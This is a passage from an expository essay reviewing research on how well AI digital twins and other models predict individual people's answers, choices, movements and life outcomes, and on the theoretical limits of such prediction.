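When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining 20% kept about three quarters of the full interview's advantage over demographic data. When they replaced the transcript with a bullet-point summary, which removed the person's way of speaking, accuracy fell to 68.7%.

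These results fit the view that observation gives an AI better rules of thumb. The twins seem to depend on a modest number of facts about the person, combined with general knowledge of people who share those facts. A model that was learning how a person thinks would presumably gain more from the remaining hour and a half. But two hours of conversation contain a lot of repetition, and a random fifth may preserve most of what is distinctive about someone. The survey may also have too few questions whose answers depend on the finer details.

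Across the five kinds of twin that Park and colleagues built, Claude Opus 5.5 was about four points more accurate than the older GPT-4o. Twins given only demographics improved almost exactly as much as those given interviews and surveys. The newer model may therefore be better at predicting how people of a given description answer, without being much better at using a two-hour interview with a particular person. This is only one comparison, and further gains are probably harder when accuracy is already high. If the pattern held over several more generations of models, it would be evidence against the idea that greater capability alone will produce a detailed understanding of individuals.

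### Money games and changed situations

The interviews did not help the twins predict what people did with money in the five games. In one game, participants decided how much of $5 to give a stranger. In another, they chose how much of $3 to send a partner, who received triple that amount and could return some of it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with only demographics were off by 0.27 and those with interviews and surveys by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and people's own choices changed by 0.21 over two weeks.

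The twins' choices barely distinguished generous participants from selfish ones. Within each game, the twins' choices correlated with the participants' at 0.11 on average across people, compared with 0.44 between participants' own choices two weeks apart. People's choices in these games are less consistent than their survey answers, so there is less to predict, but the twins predicted little of even the consistent part.

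No participant said in the interview how they would play, and Claude found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. Park and colleagues suggest that people's accounts of their values may not show how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. The model's defaults also affected its predictions. With no information about a person, it sent half the money in the trust game. The twins with interviews and surveys sent 52% on average, while the real participants sent 68%.

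The experiments tested how well the twins predict people's responses when the situation changes, which is closer to the purpose of a granular model. In one, participants said how they would feel about missing a bonus if a coin toss had decided it and if another person had. They expected to be about 0.37 standard deviations less upset by the coin toss. The twins based on interviews and surveys predicted a difference of 2.71 standard deviations. Across the five experiments, these twins overestimated the effects by a median factor of 4.9.

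Part of the exaggeration is because twins differ from each other less than people do, which makes any difference between conditions look large relative to that variation. But the twins also responded too strongly to the change in conditions. A twin like this might correctly predict that fairness matters to Ann but greatly overestimate how much a fair procedure would console her.

### Twins that hardly beat a demographic profile

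Other researchers have found much less benefit from detailed information. Many of them use Twin-2K-500, a dataset in which 2,058 US adults answered more than 500 questions over four sessions. The questions cover personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and well-known experiments on biases in judgement. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the dataset's original digital twins, which are AI simulations of the participants, had an average accuracy of 71.7%. That is 87.7% of the rate at which participants gave the same answers when asked again. The twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that the researchers tested.

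In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then ran 19 new studies on members of this panel and their twins, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The studies had 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share an article or apply for a job. Some of the studies were unpublished or newly designed, so the model could not have read their results during training. The twins' accuracy, measured by how close their answers came to the real ones, was 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers. Twins that knew only 14 demographic facts did almost as well, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

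The detailed records did help the twins tell people apart. For one question about feeling a lack of control, the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real ones rose from 0.105 with demographics alone to 0.555 with the full record, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. But across all outcomes, the average correlation with the full record was only 0.197. Peng and colleagues estimate that a conventional machine-learning model could match this if trained on about 180 other people's answers to the same question.

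Inconsistent answers do not fully explain the low correlation. Ahn and colleagues analysed a subset of the Twin-2K-500 questions that participants had answered twice, about four weeks apart. They found that 61% of the variation around each question's average was stable. The digital twins recovered only about a tenth of the stable, question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. In all four datasets Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than the language model's individual predictions, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

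The records contained more information than the AI twins used. A simple regression on the same Twin-2K-500 records explained 15.4% of the variation in how people differed from the average, compared with 5.3% for the twins. The regression had the advantage of being fitted to other participants' data, which show how each question relates to the rest of the record. Newer models did not close a similar gap in the mega-study's data. Ahn and colleagues found that published twins using GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better there than those using GPT-4.1.

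Accuracy also depends on how researchers organise the record. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, got 57.3% of new answers exactly right in one session and 55.8% in another when it read the full list of a person's earlier answers. Accuracy rose to 62.3% and 62.6% when the researchers replaced the list with a learned guide to which earlier answers matter for which questions, and in which direction. A larger model may need less help of this kind. Evidence on shortening the record is less clear. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) notes that summaries barely worsened the interview twins' predictions, whereas the original Twin-2K-500 twins did worse with a summary than with the full answers.

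An AI might learn more from what people write for their friends than from survey answers. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, tested this with Facebook posts from 125 people, averaging about 870 words per person. They gave four language models each person's posts and had the models complete a 60-question Big Five questionnaire as that person. They also ran the models without posts to get their default answers.

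GPT-4's estimates of users' openness, scored from 1 to 5, were off by 0.50 on average with their posts and 0.58 without them, so the posts helped somewhat. Drawing scores at random from a large population gave an average error of 0.68, but two smaller models were off by only 0.47 without any posts. GPT-4's accuracy also varied widely between people. Because it answered as if nearly everyone were fairly open, it was off by about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and about 1.1 for the least open quarter. All four models are old and the posts were short, so this is weak evidence about what current systems could learn from years of someone's writing.

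### Why the studies disagree

Park and colleagues answer the mega-study's criticisms by running similar tests on their own twins. For comparison, they had Claude answer the survey questions as a generic respondent, without telling it anything about the person. Twins given only demographics agreed with the generic respondent 75% of the time and with the person they represented 61% of the time, so they behaved much as the critics describe. Twins given interviews and surveys agreed with the generic respondent 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time. These twins also agreed with the person 3.6 points more often than with a demographic prediction.

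The mega-study's twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views. Park and colleagues found that the accuracy of their best twins varied by education, income and ideology no more than the consistency of participants' own answers did. Some groups may therefore be harder to predict partly because their own answers change more.

This is a good reply for attitude surveys, but it doesn't show that the critics' twins would have succeeded with a better model, because the two teams gave their twins different tasks. A General Social Survey question about abortion is closely related to other survey answers, and the interview covers politics and religion at length. The mega-study asked about topics such as luxury goods and storytelling, which may have little connection to a person's earlier answers. Park and colleagues say that an interview about fashion would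 be little use for predicting answers about exercise.

Ahn and colleagues found that the Twin-2K-500 twins recovered about a quarter of the stable, question-specific variation on ten questions about support for particular policies, but less than a hundredth on the 29 questions outside that policy task. The model may have lacked relevant information or failed to use the information it had. Political answers are not always easy to predict, however, as Peng and colleagues found that their twins did worse on political questions than on social ones.

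The scores are also hard to compare. For survey questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues report a correlation across people of 0.64, against 0.76 for people's own answers two weeks apart. The 0.64 is far above the mega-study's 0.197, partly because it estimates what the correlation would be if people answered on a continuous scale, which generally gives a higher number. Ahn and colleagues did not test the newer interview twins. The clearest way to settle the dispute would be to build twins from the same interviews and surveys, ask them the mega-study's questions, and compare them with the average answer. It would help if an independent team did this, since three of the researchers who built the interview twins have co-founded a company that develops AI simulations of people, although they did so after designing the study and collecting the data.

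Researchers also disagree about whether twins' answers have the same statistical structure as people's. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) examines this question. In the data from Park and colleagues, the structure differed. Even with interviews and surveys, correlations between the twins' answers to different questions were 1.74 times as strong as in real people. The twins' political attitudes also followed their ideology more closely, with an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.26 in the participants.

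Real people are less consistent than their labels suggest. A digital twin of a progressive who owns guns and distrusts trade unions may get most of her answers right by treating her as a typical progressive, but it would then get wrong exactly those opinions that an observer could learn only from her. Current twins tend to place people too close to familiar types, which matters for the claim that a capable AI could locate an individual within a range of people it can already model.

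### A model trained on choices

Researchers can train a general language model on what many people actually chose, instead of giving it a description of one person. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues built Centaur, described in *Nature* in 2025, by fine-tuning Meta's model Llama 3.1 on text versions of 160 psychology experiments, with more than ten million choices by over 60,000 participants. In almost every experiment they compared, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than the models psychologists had built for particular tasks.

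Centaur predicts a person's next choice from the experiment's instructions and that person's earlier choices in it. It can therefore adjust to the individual, like the network that Dezfouli and colleagues used to steer people, but it has no other information about them. It mainly models how people in general behave in laboratory tasks. Someone's first fifty choices between two slot machines may predict the fifty-first well without helping to predict whether that person will change jobs.

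Critics of Centaur doubt that it works like a human mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, where people manage about seven, and could respond within a millisecond if told to. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed or changed the instructions in several tasks and found that Centaur could still predict the original choices fairly well. They suspect it relies partly on statistical patterns in the sequence of choices. Both findings are reasons not to expect Centaur to predict well in situations unlike its training data, though neither makes its predictions wrong.

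Peng and colleagues, who ran the mega-study, also tried Centaur as the basis for digital twins. They report that it performed poorly overall, though the cause may have been the older Llama model or the way they formatted the questions. Training on many people's choices may still help with the economic games, where interviews failed. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model on other participants' data and reduced the average error in those games to 0.24, but only by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

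### What mail, browsing and purchases could add

These tests mostly score predictions of what people say about themselves. Many of the survey's questions about behaviour, such as whether someone voted, also rely on self-report. The games involved real decisions, but the bonus was at most $10. None of the twin studies tested whether the model could guess what someone was thinking at a particular moment, as participants do in Ickes's experiments, or which argument would change that person's mind. The tests are therefore good evidence about how well AI predicts attitudes, but much weaker evidence about whether it has a granular model.

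A personal agent, an AI system that manages a user's mail, browsing and purchases, would see much more of what the user does. Suppose Ann tells an interviewer that she values punctuality, but her mail shows that she answers her sister within five minutes and her accountant after nine days. The agent could learn both facts and notice when the pattern changes. Most people who judge others never get prompt feedback, but the agent could predict Ann's reply to a message, see the real one within hours, and collect thousands of such results in a year.

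Much of this record would be repetitive, though. Someone who buys the same coffee every week is easy to predict without any model of how they think, so a fair test would need a baseline that assumes the person will repeat their habits. The interesting cases would be departures from habit, such as the week Ann suddenly answers her accountant at once. The record might not contain the reason, because people settle many things in conversations at home that aren't recorded.

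Researchers have only begun to measure what such records add. Park and colleagues cite work by Omar Shaikh and colleagues (2025) as a sign that a model can accurately predict someone's later behaviour from a record of their everyday computer use, collected with consent. They add that the model's confidence was well calibrated, so predictions made with 70% confidence, for example, were right about 70% of the time. They propose adding such records to interviews but have not tested the combination. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes that published studies have lacked twins built from the mixed data that companies already hold, such as customer records and loyalty programme data. No published study appears to have compared an interview twin with one that has a year of the same person's mail and purchases.

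Such a comparison would be harder to interpret if the agent were already helping the person. If it drafts Ann's replies and she usually sends them unchanged, its predictions will look accurate even if she would have written something quite different herself. Researchers would have to test it on decisions she made before seeing any suggestion.

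## How much of behaviour could be predicted at all

A limit on how well behaviour can be predicted means little unless it specifies what is being predicted, in how much detail, and how far ahead. For example, a personal agent with every message Ann had sent for ten years could predict with near certainty that she would be asleep at three tomorrow morning, but it couldn't write out the email she will send her sister next March.

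### Answering the same question twice

People are inconsistent even over short periods. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which compares language models with people, uses personality data in which some items appear twice in identical words. People gave the same answer both times in about 73% of cases. In another task, people said how strongly they would believe a claim if 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of scientists agreed on it. In about 48% of cases, their belief fell at least once as the agreement rose. The language models' answers never showed such a drop, so a digital twin that answers as coherently as they do would mispredict many people.

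People are also inconsistent when they reason. *Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning* (2026) found that people who took a reasoning test twice gave answers closer to their own earlier ones than to other people's. But whether two sets of answers came from the same person explained only a small part of the difference between them.

Self-agreement is a useful benchmark, but a predictor could score higher. Participants in the study by Park and colleagues repeated 79.5% of their survey answers. A predictor might get more than that right, because a person's inconsistency affects both answers when two of their answers are compared, but only one when an answer is compared with a prediction.

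Suppose Ann usually answers yes to a particular yes-or-no question, and gives that answer with probability p each time. She agrees with herself if she says yes both times, which has probability p², or no both times, which has probability (1 − p)². So

self-agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

If Ann usually answers yes, and does so with probability p, a predictor that always predicts yes will be right with probability p. If p is 0.9, Ann agrees with herself 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the time, but the predictor is right 90% of the time. In general, her self-agreement is a = p² + (1 − p)², which gives p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. For a = 0.795, p is about 0.88, so a perfect predictor could get about 88% of the answers right.

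This calculation assumes that Ann's two answers are independent and that p stays the same over the two weeks. It also assumes that p is the same for every person and question, which is clearly false. If people were instead completely consistent on 59% of the questions and tossed a coin on the other 41%, they would still agree with themselves on 79.5% (59% plus half of 41%), but the best possible predictor would also score 79.5%. The real ceiling for yes-or-no questions would be between 79.5% and the higher figure calculated above. Allowing more than two answers raises that higher figure only to about 89%.

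If the other assumptions are wrong, the estimated ceiling could be too high or too low. If people remembered their first answers and repeated them, self-agreement would overstate their consistency, and the true ceiling would be lower. If some people changed their answers because they had lost a job in between, a predictor that knew about the job loss could beat the ceiling. The best digital twins, at about 75%, are below even the lowest of these figures.

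### Gambles and slot machines

Models can predict people's choices between gambles slightly better than the same people's earlier choices do. Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues (2023), in *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory*, analysed an experiment in which 142 people chose between the same 91 pairs of lotteries twice, about two weeks apart, with one of their choices affecting their pay. They made the same choice both times for about 71% of the pairs. Two mathematical models fitted to each person's first set of choices correctly predicted 73% and 74% of the second set.

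The models captured hardly anything about individuals, though. In 87 of the 91 pairs, the more popular lottery was the same both times. The averages that Kovalenko and colleagues report imply that predicting the more popular lottery for everyone would have been right about 72% of the time. The individual models, fitted to a whole battery of gambles two weeks earlier, were therefore one or two percentage points more accurate.

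Some of the disagreement between people was stable, because they did have preferences of their own. If everybody chose the popular lottery in a pair with the same probability p, the proportion who switched would be 2p(1 − p), or 32% for a pair in which 80% chose the popular lottery. This formula matched the data fairly well, but it predicted too many switches, especially for pairs that divided people almost evenly.

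Kovalenko and colleagues think that better models won't help much because choice is inherently probabilistic. They used one of the models to estimate how likely each person was to choose each lottery. If those estimates were right, the model should have predicted about 75% of the second set of choices, close to the 74% it achieved. For more than half of the participants, it would have had less than a 5% chance of getting over 85% right. But the argument relies on probabilities that come from the model itself. Any pattern the model misses is treated as randomness, so its predicted accuracy could be 75% even if a better model could reach 85%.

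Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) address this problem with much more flexible models in *Random Exploration is Random*. They combined data from 1,392 people who had made more than 1.27 million choices between two slot machines with unknown average payouts. In each game, the experimenters dictated the first four choices to control what participants knew about the machines. Participants then made either one or six free choices. Someone with six choices left has a reason to try the machine that looks worse, because what they learn can help with later choices.

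People's first free choice was more erratic in six-choice games, when they had five more to come. The standard model of the task treats this extra variation as noise, but it might come from a strategy too complicated for that model to capture. To test this, Luo and colleagues trained several kinds of neural network on the same choices. If people were using such a strategy, the networks should have improved on the standard model's predictions most in the six-choice games.

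| First free choice in | Standard model, fitted to each person | Neural networks told who was playing |
|---|---|---|
| One-choice games | 79.9% | 81.9% |
| Six-choice games | 73.7% | 75.9% |

The networks predicted both kinds of choice about two percentage points better, so the gap between the two kinds barely changed. The gap was present in the first game people played and remained when the networks could use information from earlier games. Luo and colleagues conclude that much of this exploration really is random. Their results are good evidence that the standard model's simplicity doesn't explain the gap. But the networks had data only on who was playing and what had happened in the games. An observer who could also see where people looked, or how long they hesitated, might predict some of the choices the networks missed.

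People also became easier to predict as they had fewer of their six choices left and exploring became less useful. An observer could use this to predict when Ann will be erratic, even if it can't predict what she will do. She is probably harder to predict in her first week in a new city, when she has months to return to any good restaurant she finds, than on her last evening there.

### Where someone will be in an hour

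The best-known estimate of how predictable people are comes from records of where they take their phones. *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song et al., 2010) used three months of billing records from 50,000 mobile phone users. The records gave the nearest phone tower for each call, and each tower covered about three square kilometres on average. For a typical user, about 70% of the hours had no call and so no location, and the researchers had to estimate what the complete record would have been. They dropped the 5,000 users with the largest gaps.

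They measured each user's unpredictability as entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a choice between 64 equally likely places has six, because it takes six yes-or-no questions to find the right one. A typical user moving at random between the places they visited would have had an entropy of about six bits. But people spend most of their time in a few places and visit them in a regular order. Someone who is at home at 7 a.m. on a Monday and at the office by 9 will probably do the same next Monday. Taking order and timing into account reduced the typical entropy to about 0.8 bits per hour, equivalent to choosing between about 1.74 (2^0.8) equally likely places.

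Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, converts entropy into a limit on accuracy. If a person moves between N places with entropy S, and a predictor is right with probability Π, then

S ≤ H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1),

where H(Π) = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π).

H(Π) is the uncertainty about whether the prediction is right. The other term is the probability that it is wrong, multiplied by the most uncertainty that could then remain about which of the other N − 1 places the person is in. Suppose a predictor were right 95% of the time about someone with 64 places. H(0.95) is 0.29 bits and the other term is 0.05 × log₂ 63, or 0.30 bits, so the person's entropy could be at most 0.59 bits. Song and colleagues measured 0.8 bits for the typical user, so no predictor can be that accurate about them. At 93% accuracy, the two terms are 0.37 and 0.42 bits, which add up to 0.78 after rounding.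 That is almost exactly the measured entropy, so the limit is about 93%.

Most users had a predictability limit close to 93%, and nobody's was below 80%. People who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres were as predictable as people who stayed within about ten. Song and colleagues did not build a predictor that reached 93%, but they did show directly that users were in their most usual place for a given hour of the week about 70% of the time, rising to about 90% at night.

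Most of this predictability comes from people staying where they are. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, studied 604 people, mostly students in Copenhagen, whose phones recorded their locations over months or years. With areas and time intervals similar to those in the phone-tower study, they found a predictability limit of 95.5%. But predicting that people would still be in the same place an hour later was right 88.3% of the time. When the researchers left out the time people stayed in one place and considered only where they went next, the limit fell to 71.1%. A simple model that predicted the most common next stop from the current place was right 39.8% of the time.

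*Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (Cuttone, Lehmann and González, 2016) found almost the same result with 454 people from the same Copenhagen project.

| What the observer predicts | Estimated limit | Accuracy of a simple method |
|---|---|---|
| Phone-tower area in the next hour (Song and colleagues) | 93% | 70% |
| 1.7 km square in the next hour (Ikanovic and Mollgaard) | 95.5% | 88.3% |
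| Next place the person goes (Ikanovic and Mollgaard) | 71.1% | 39.8% |
| Next place the person goes (Cuttone and colleagues) | 68% | about 40% |

The limit also depends on the size of the places and the length of the intervals. Smaller places lower it, because an observer who can say which district Ann is in may not know which building. An observer who counts the whole country as one place will nearly always be right. Shorter intervals raise the limit, because hardly anyone moves in the next minute. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which the limit fell only from about 93% to 90% as the places shrank from about three square kilometres to the size of a building. *Web Routineness and Limits of Predictability* (2020) found the same problem with browsing, where predicting where someone will go next is trivial if every website counts as the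 same place.

Simple methods can look very accurate when the question is coarse. Lu, Wetter and colleagues, in *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility*, studied 500,000 phone users in Côte d'Ivoire and estimated that predictions of their location could be right at most 88% of the time. Simple models that used only the last few places a person had been were right at least 87% of the time. But according to Cuttone and colleagues, the task was to predict which county-sized area someone would be in at the end of the day. Such a prediction is useful for planning roads, but not precise enough for meeting someone.

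Even for the original question, 93% may be too high. Fano's inequality allows for a person who isn't in the predicted place being equally likely to be in any of the others. If Ann had only two realistic alternatives to the predicted place at any moment, the limit would be about 84% with the same 0.8 bits of entropy. Smith and colleagues, as described by Xu and colleagues, count only the places a person can reach in one step. Cuttone and colleagues report that this lowers the limit to between 81% and 85%.

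The estimates can also be too low. *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility* (Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues, 2019) reports neural networks that did better than the estimated upper limit. No predictor can beat a true limit, so the method must have overestimated the entropy of those records. One likely reason is that researchers estimate entropy from repeated stretches in a record of limited length, and can miss patterns that take longer to repeat. If Ann visits her mother on the first Sunday of every third month, a three-month record can't reveal the pattern.

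New places are a harder problem. Cuttone and colleagues found that 20–25% of people's moves were to places they had never been before, and that they visited about 70% of their places only once. An observer who knows only where Ann has been can't predict which new restaurant she will try, though one who reads her messages might see the booking.

### Children's lives six years ahead

Routine helps predict where someone will be in an hour, but routines change over several years. Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested predictions over this longer period in the Fragile Families Challenge, reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They used a study that had followed thousands of American families since their children were born around 2000. By the time the children were nine, the study had collected 12,942 variables, including family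 income, test scores and teachers' reports of the children's behaviour. The organisers gave researchers these data, along with the outcomes at age 15 for about half of the families. The researchers had to predict the outcomes for the rest.

Models were scored by R², the proportion by which they reduced the average squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone. A perfect model scores 1, and one no better than predicting the average scores 0. The best scores among 160 teams were about 0.23 for material hardship (problems such as being unable to pay for food or rent) and 0.19 for the children's school grades. No team scored above about 0.06 on the other four outcomes: the child's perseverance, eviction from the home, and whether the main carer lost a job or took part in job training.

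An R² of 0.19 leaves 81% of the squared error, so the typical error is √0.81, or 90%, of what it would be if one predicted the average grade for every child. With thousands of variables, 160 teams therefore reduced the typical error by only about 10%. The best models were also only slightly better than a simple one that used four variables.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, wanted to know why. They divide a model's expected squared error into two parts:

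prediction error = irreducible error + learning error.

If a large group of children gave identical answers to every question in the data, a model must predict the same grade for all of them, and the best prediction is the group's average. Irreducible error is the variance of the children's grades around that average, and learning error is the squared distance between the model's prediction and the average. If the grades average 3.0 with a variance of 0.36 and the model predicts 2.8, the irreducible error is 0.36, the learning error is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.40. A better algorithm or more training data could remove the 0.04. Reducing the 0.36 would require new information about the children or a different outcome to predict.

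To find out what the data had missed, Lundberg and colleagues held 114 interviews with members of 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much better or worse than the best model had predicted. One of them, whom they call Bella, had a happy childhood and two parents with steady jobs. Then her father died, her grades fell, and she eventually dropped out of school. Another child, Charles, attended an online school from the family dining room, but in the term being predicted he was working in the basement, where he often played video games instead. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15, and he reported 1.75. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered.

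No survey of nine-year-olds could have recorded these events, because they hadn't happened yet. In other cases, the survey left out something important that it could have recorded, such as a girl's network of friends and relatives, or recorded it only in broad categories. What mattered seemed to differ from child to child, and the interviews did not reveal a short list of missing questions that would have made the predictions much better.

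The interviews explain how irreducible error arises, but not how much of the total error was irreducible. Measuring that directly would require comparing the outcomes of children who gave identical answers, and with 12,942 variables and only 2,121 children to learn from, hardly any two would have done so. Some of the error may have been learning error that a larger study would reduce. An R² of 0.19 is therefore evidence of how much could be predicted from those data in 2020, not of how much will remain unpredictable.

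Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object more generally to calling error "irreducible" without saying what information the predictor has. Someone who knew only Bella's first nine years could not have predicted her father's death, but his doctor might have. Yan and Rahal separate error that comes from not knowing enough, which researchers can in principle remove, from any randomness that would remain if they knew everything relevant. They argue that nobody can measure the second kind on its own, because nobody can tell whether there is more to learn.

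This is true by definition, but some information is impossible to get in time. Nobody could have told the teams in advance that Charles would move to the basement. Predictability also depends on what is being predicted. Yan and Rahal point out that it is easier to predict how someone will vote in the next election than in three elections' time, and whether they will have a child than when. An AI that talks to Ann every day can keep making short-term predictions and correcting them, so the Fragile Families results are weak evidence about how well it would do. They are much stronger evidence against the idea that it could learn enough about her this year to know what her life will be like in six years.

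Some outcomes are hard to predict because they depend on many other people. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how widely posts on Twitter would spread. They knew a great deal about the users and the content, including how well identical content had done before, but their best model explained less than half of the variation. In a simulated network, they could do much better if they knew everything about it in advance, but even small errors in judging a post's quality reduced the accuracy substantially. An observer who could predict exactly what Ann will post might therefore still predict poorly how widely it will spread.

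Martin and colleagues also warn against comparing predictions made before something starts with predictions made partway through. A film's opening weekend predicts its total earnings very well, but comes too late to help anyone decide whether to make the film. An agent that sees the first two lines of Ann's reply has a similar advantage over one that must predict it before she starts typing.

### People who try to be unpredictable

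The people in these studies had no reason to hide what they would do next. In the early 1950s, David Hagelbarger at Bell Labs built a machine to predict the choices of people who were trying to be unpredictable. His colleague Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simpler version. In each round, the player chose one of two options, such as left or right, and the machine won if it guessed the choice correctly.

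Shannon's machine recorded whether the player had won the last round, whether they had won the one before, and whether they had switched options in between. This gave eight possible situations, and for each one the machine stored whether the player had switched or kept the same option the last two times it came up. If the player had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted they would do it again. Otherwise it predicted at random. For example, if Ann had switched the last two times she lost two rounds in a row with the same option, the machine would predict that she would switch the next time that happened.

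This was enough to beat most people. Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53.3%. That is a small advantage, but over so many rounds it is far too large to be luck. When the engineers connected the two machines to play each other, Shannon's won by about 55 to 45, although it was simpler.

Neither machine modelled anyone's thoughts, and a player who knew the rule could exploit it. In each of the eight situations, they could stick twice, so that the machine predicted they would stick again, then switch twice, and keep alternating like this. They would be certain to win every second round in that situation and would win half of the others by luck, or 75% overall. People found this hard to do in their heads. A player who tossed a coin for every choice would win about half the time against any machine that couldn't predict the coin, including these two.

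People can make their choices harder to predict by tossing a coin, which does them no harm unless the choice matters, as when a person lets a coin decide which job to take and gives up the chance to choose the better one. An observer can also predict that someone will toss a coin without knowing how it will land. To be unpredictable in everything important, people would have to stop acting on their own preferences, and most won't do that just to frustrate an observer.

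The philosopher Michael Scriven argued that a determined person could do better than a coin. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), he imagined someone whose main aim is to do the opposite of what a predictor expects. The argument works even if everything the person does has a cause, and even if the predictor keeps its prediction secret:

1. The predictor works out what Ann will do from facts about her and the laws that govern her behaviour.
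2. Ann could have the same facts, the same laws and the same ability to calculate.
3. She could then work out the prediction for herself and do something else.
4. So the predictor can't be sure of predicting her.

David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that both sides need time to finish their calculations. The predictor has to work through Ann's reasoning, including her attempt to work out the prediction, and Ann has to work through the predictor's reasoning to avoid doing what it predicts. Suppose each needs an hour more than the other has. Either one could have that extra hour, but they can't both have it. Scriven assumed that because each could have enough time against a given opponent, both could have enough at once.

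The reply shows that Scriven's argument can't rule out predicting Ann, though it doesn't prove that anyone can. It also shows that the outcome depends partly on who can calculate more. That favours a fast machine over an unaided person, who can't realistically work through everything the machine does. The outcome is less clear if Ann has an equally powerful AI of her own and follows its advice.

Ann can prove a predictor wrong without calculating anything if it tells her what it predicts. In a café, for example, she can order coffee if told she will order tea, and tea if told she will order coffee. A predictor that knew her perfectly could still be right every time if it kept its prediction hidden until she had ordered. Once she hears a prediction, it becomes one of the causes of what she does, so a predictor that tells her first has to find a prediction that will still be true after she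 hears it. Neither tea nor coffee meets that condition here.

In other cases, a published prediction can still come true even if people react to it, as the economist Herbert Simon showed for election forecasts in 1954. Suppose that publishing a forecast of 50% for a candidate would lead to a result of 57%, because her supporters would make more effort to vote, while a forecast of 60% would lead to a result of 54%, because some of them would stay at home. If the effect changes steadily in between, a forecast of about 55% will come true. This works because voters' reactions change gradually and a vote share can take intermediate values, unlike Ann's choice between tea and coffee.

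Hearing a prediction about themselves can affect what people do, even though most are not trying to defy it. If an agent tells Ann that she will probably have given up the gym by March, she may keep going out of pride, or stop sooner because continuing seems pointless. Either way, comparing the prediction with what she does no longer shows how well the agent understood her before it spoke. To measure that, researchers would have to record the prediction and keep it from her until March.

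## Whether behaviour reveals the mind that produced it

An agent could correctly predict that Ann would give up the gym by March and still be wrong about why. It might blame boredom when the real reason was a change in her work shifts. The error won't affect its predictions until something happens that matters under only one explanation, such as Ann going back to her old shifts.

Identifiability is whether the available observations fit only one underlying mechanism or several. Some differences between mechanisms never affect behaviour, and an observer who only wants to predict Ann can ignore them. Its predictions can fail, though, when several mechanisms fit everything it has seen but would produce different behaviour in situations it hasn't seen.

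### Experiments on a sealed machine

The mathematician Edward Moore's *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) examines what an experimenter can learn about a machine without opening it. Each machine has a finite number of internal states, and each input moves it to another state by fixed rules. The experimenter sees only the output. According to *Inexhaustible uncertainty*, a text on the University of Auckland's website, Moore proved that there is a machine for which some experiment can distinguish any given pair of states, but no experiment can determine which state the machine started in.

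A box with a lamp and two buttons is enough to show how this happens.

| State | Lamp | Left button leads to | Right button leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | D | C |
| B | off | A | C |
| C | off | D | D |
| D | on | B | B |

Suppose the experimenter has this table and finds the lamp off, so the box is in A, B or C. If she presses the left button and the lamp comes on, the box started in A or C. But it is now in D either way, so she can't find out which by any later test. If she presses the right button first and the lamp stays off, the box started in A or B, and it is now in C either way. So if the box started in A, she will always be left with two possible starting states. If she had two identical boxes in the same state, she could press a different button on each and find out.

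Asking a person a question can change the state of mind it was meant to reveal. If we ask Ann whether she resents her brother, the question may change how she feels about him, and we can't compare her with an identical Ann who wasn't asked.

The experimenter had the table, but an observer of Ann has to work out the rules as well as the state. Moore proved that for any experiment on a machine, some other machine would give the same outputs during the experiment and behave differently later. For example, a second machine could copy the first for a thousand presses and then do something else, though it would need many more states to keep count. Moore also showed that if the experimenter knows a limit on the number of states, and the machine can always get back to any of them, a long enough experiment identifies the machine, apart from differences that never affect its output. Neither condition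 holds for people, since nobody knows how many states Ann has, and she can't return to the one she was in before her father fell ill.

An observer might ignore the mechanism and just record how Ann responds to each situation. Bar-Yam (2013), in *The Limits of Phenomenology*, calculates how long that record would have to be. Pavlov's experiments with dogs involved three yes-or-no conditions: whether a bell had previously accompanied food, whether it was ringing now, and whether food was present. These make eight combinations, so a list of eight responses fully describes how the dog responds in the experiment. Each further condition doubles the list. A sentence of nearly 200 letters carries roughly 200 bits, so there are about 2^200, or 10^60, possible sentences to respond to.

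No person or AI system works from such a list, so the calculation doesn't show that predictions about Ann will fail. It does show that almost all of them depend on an assumption about how the situations she has met relate to those she hasn't. Observations can test this assumption in only a tiny fraction of cases.

### Goals and mistakes

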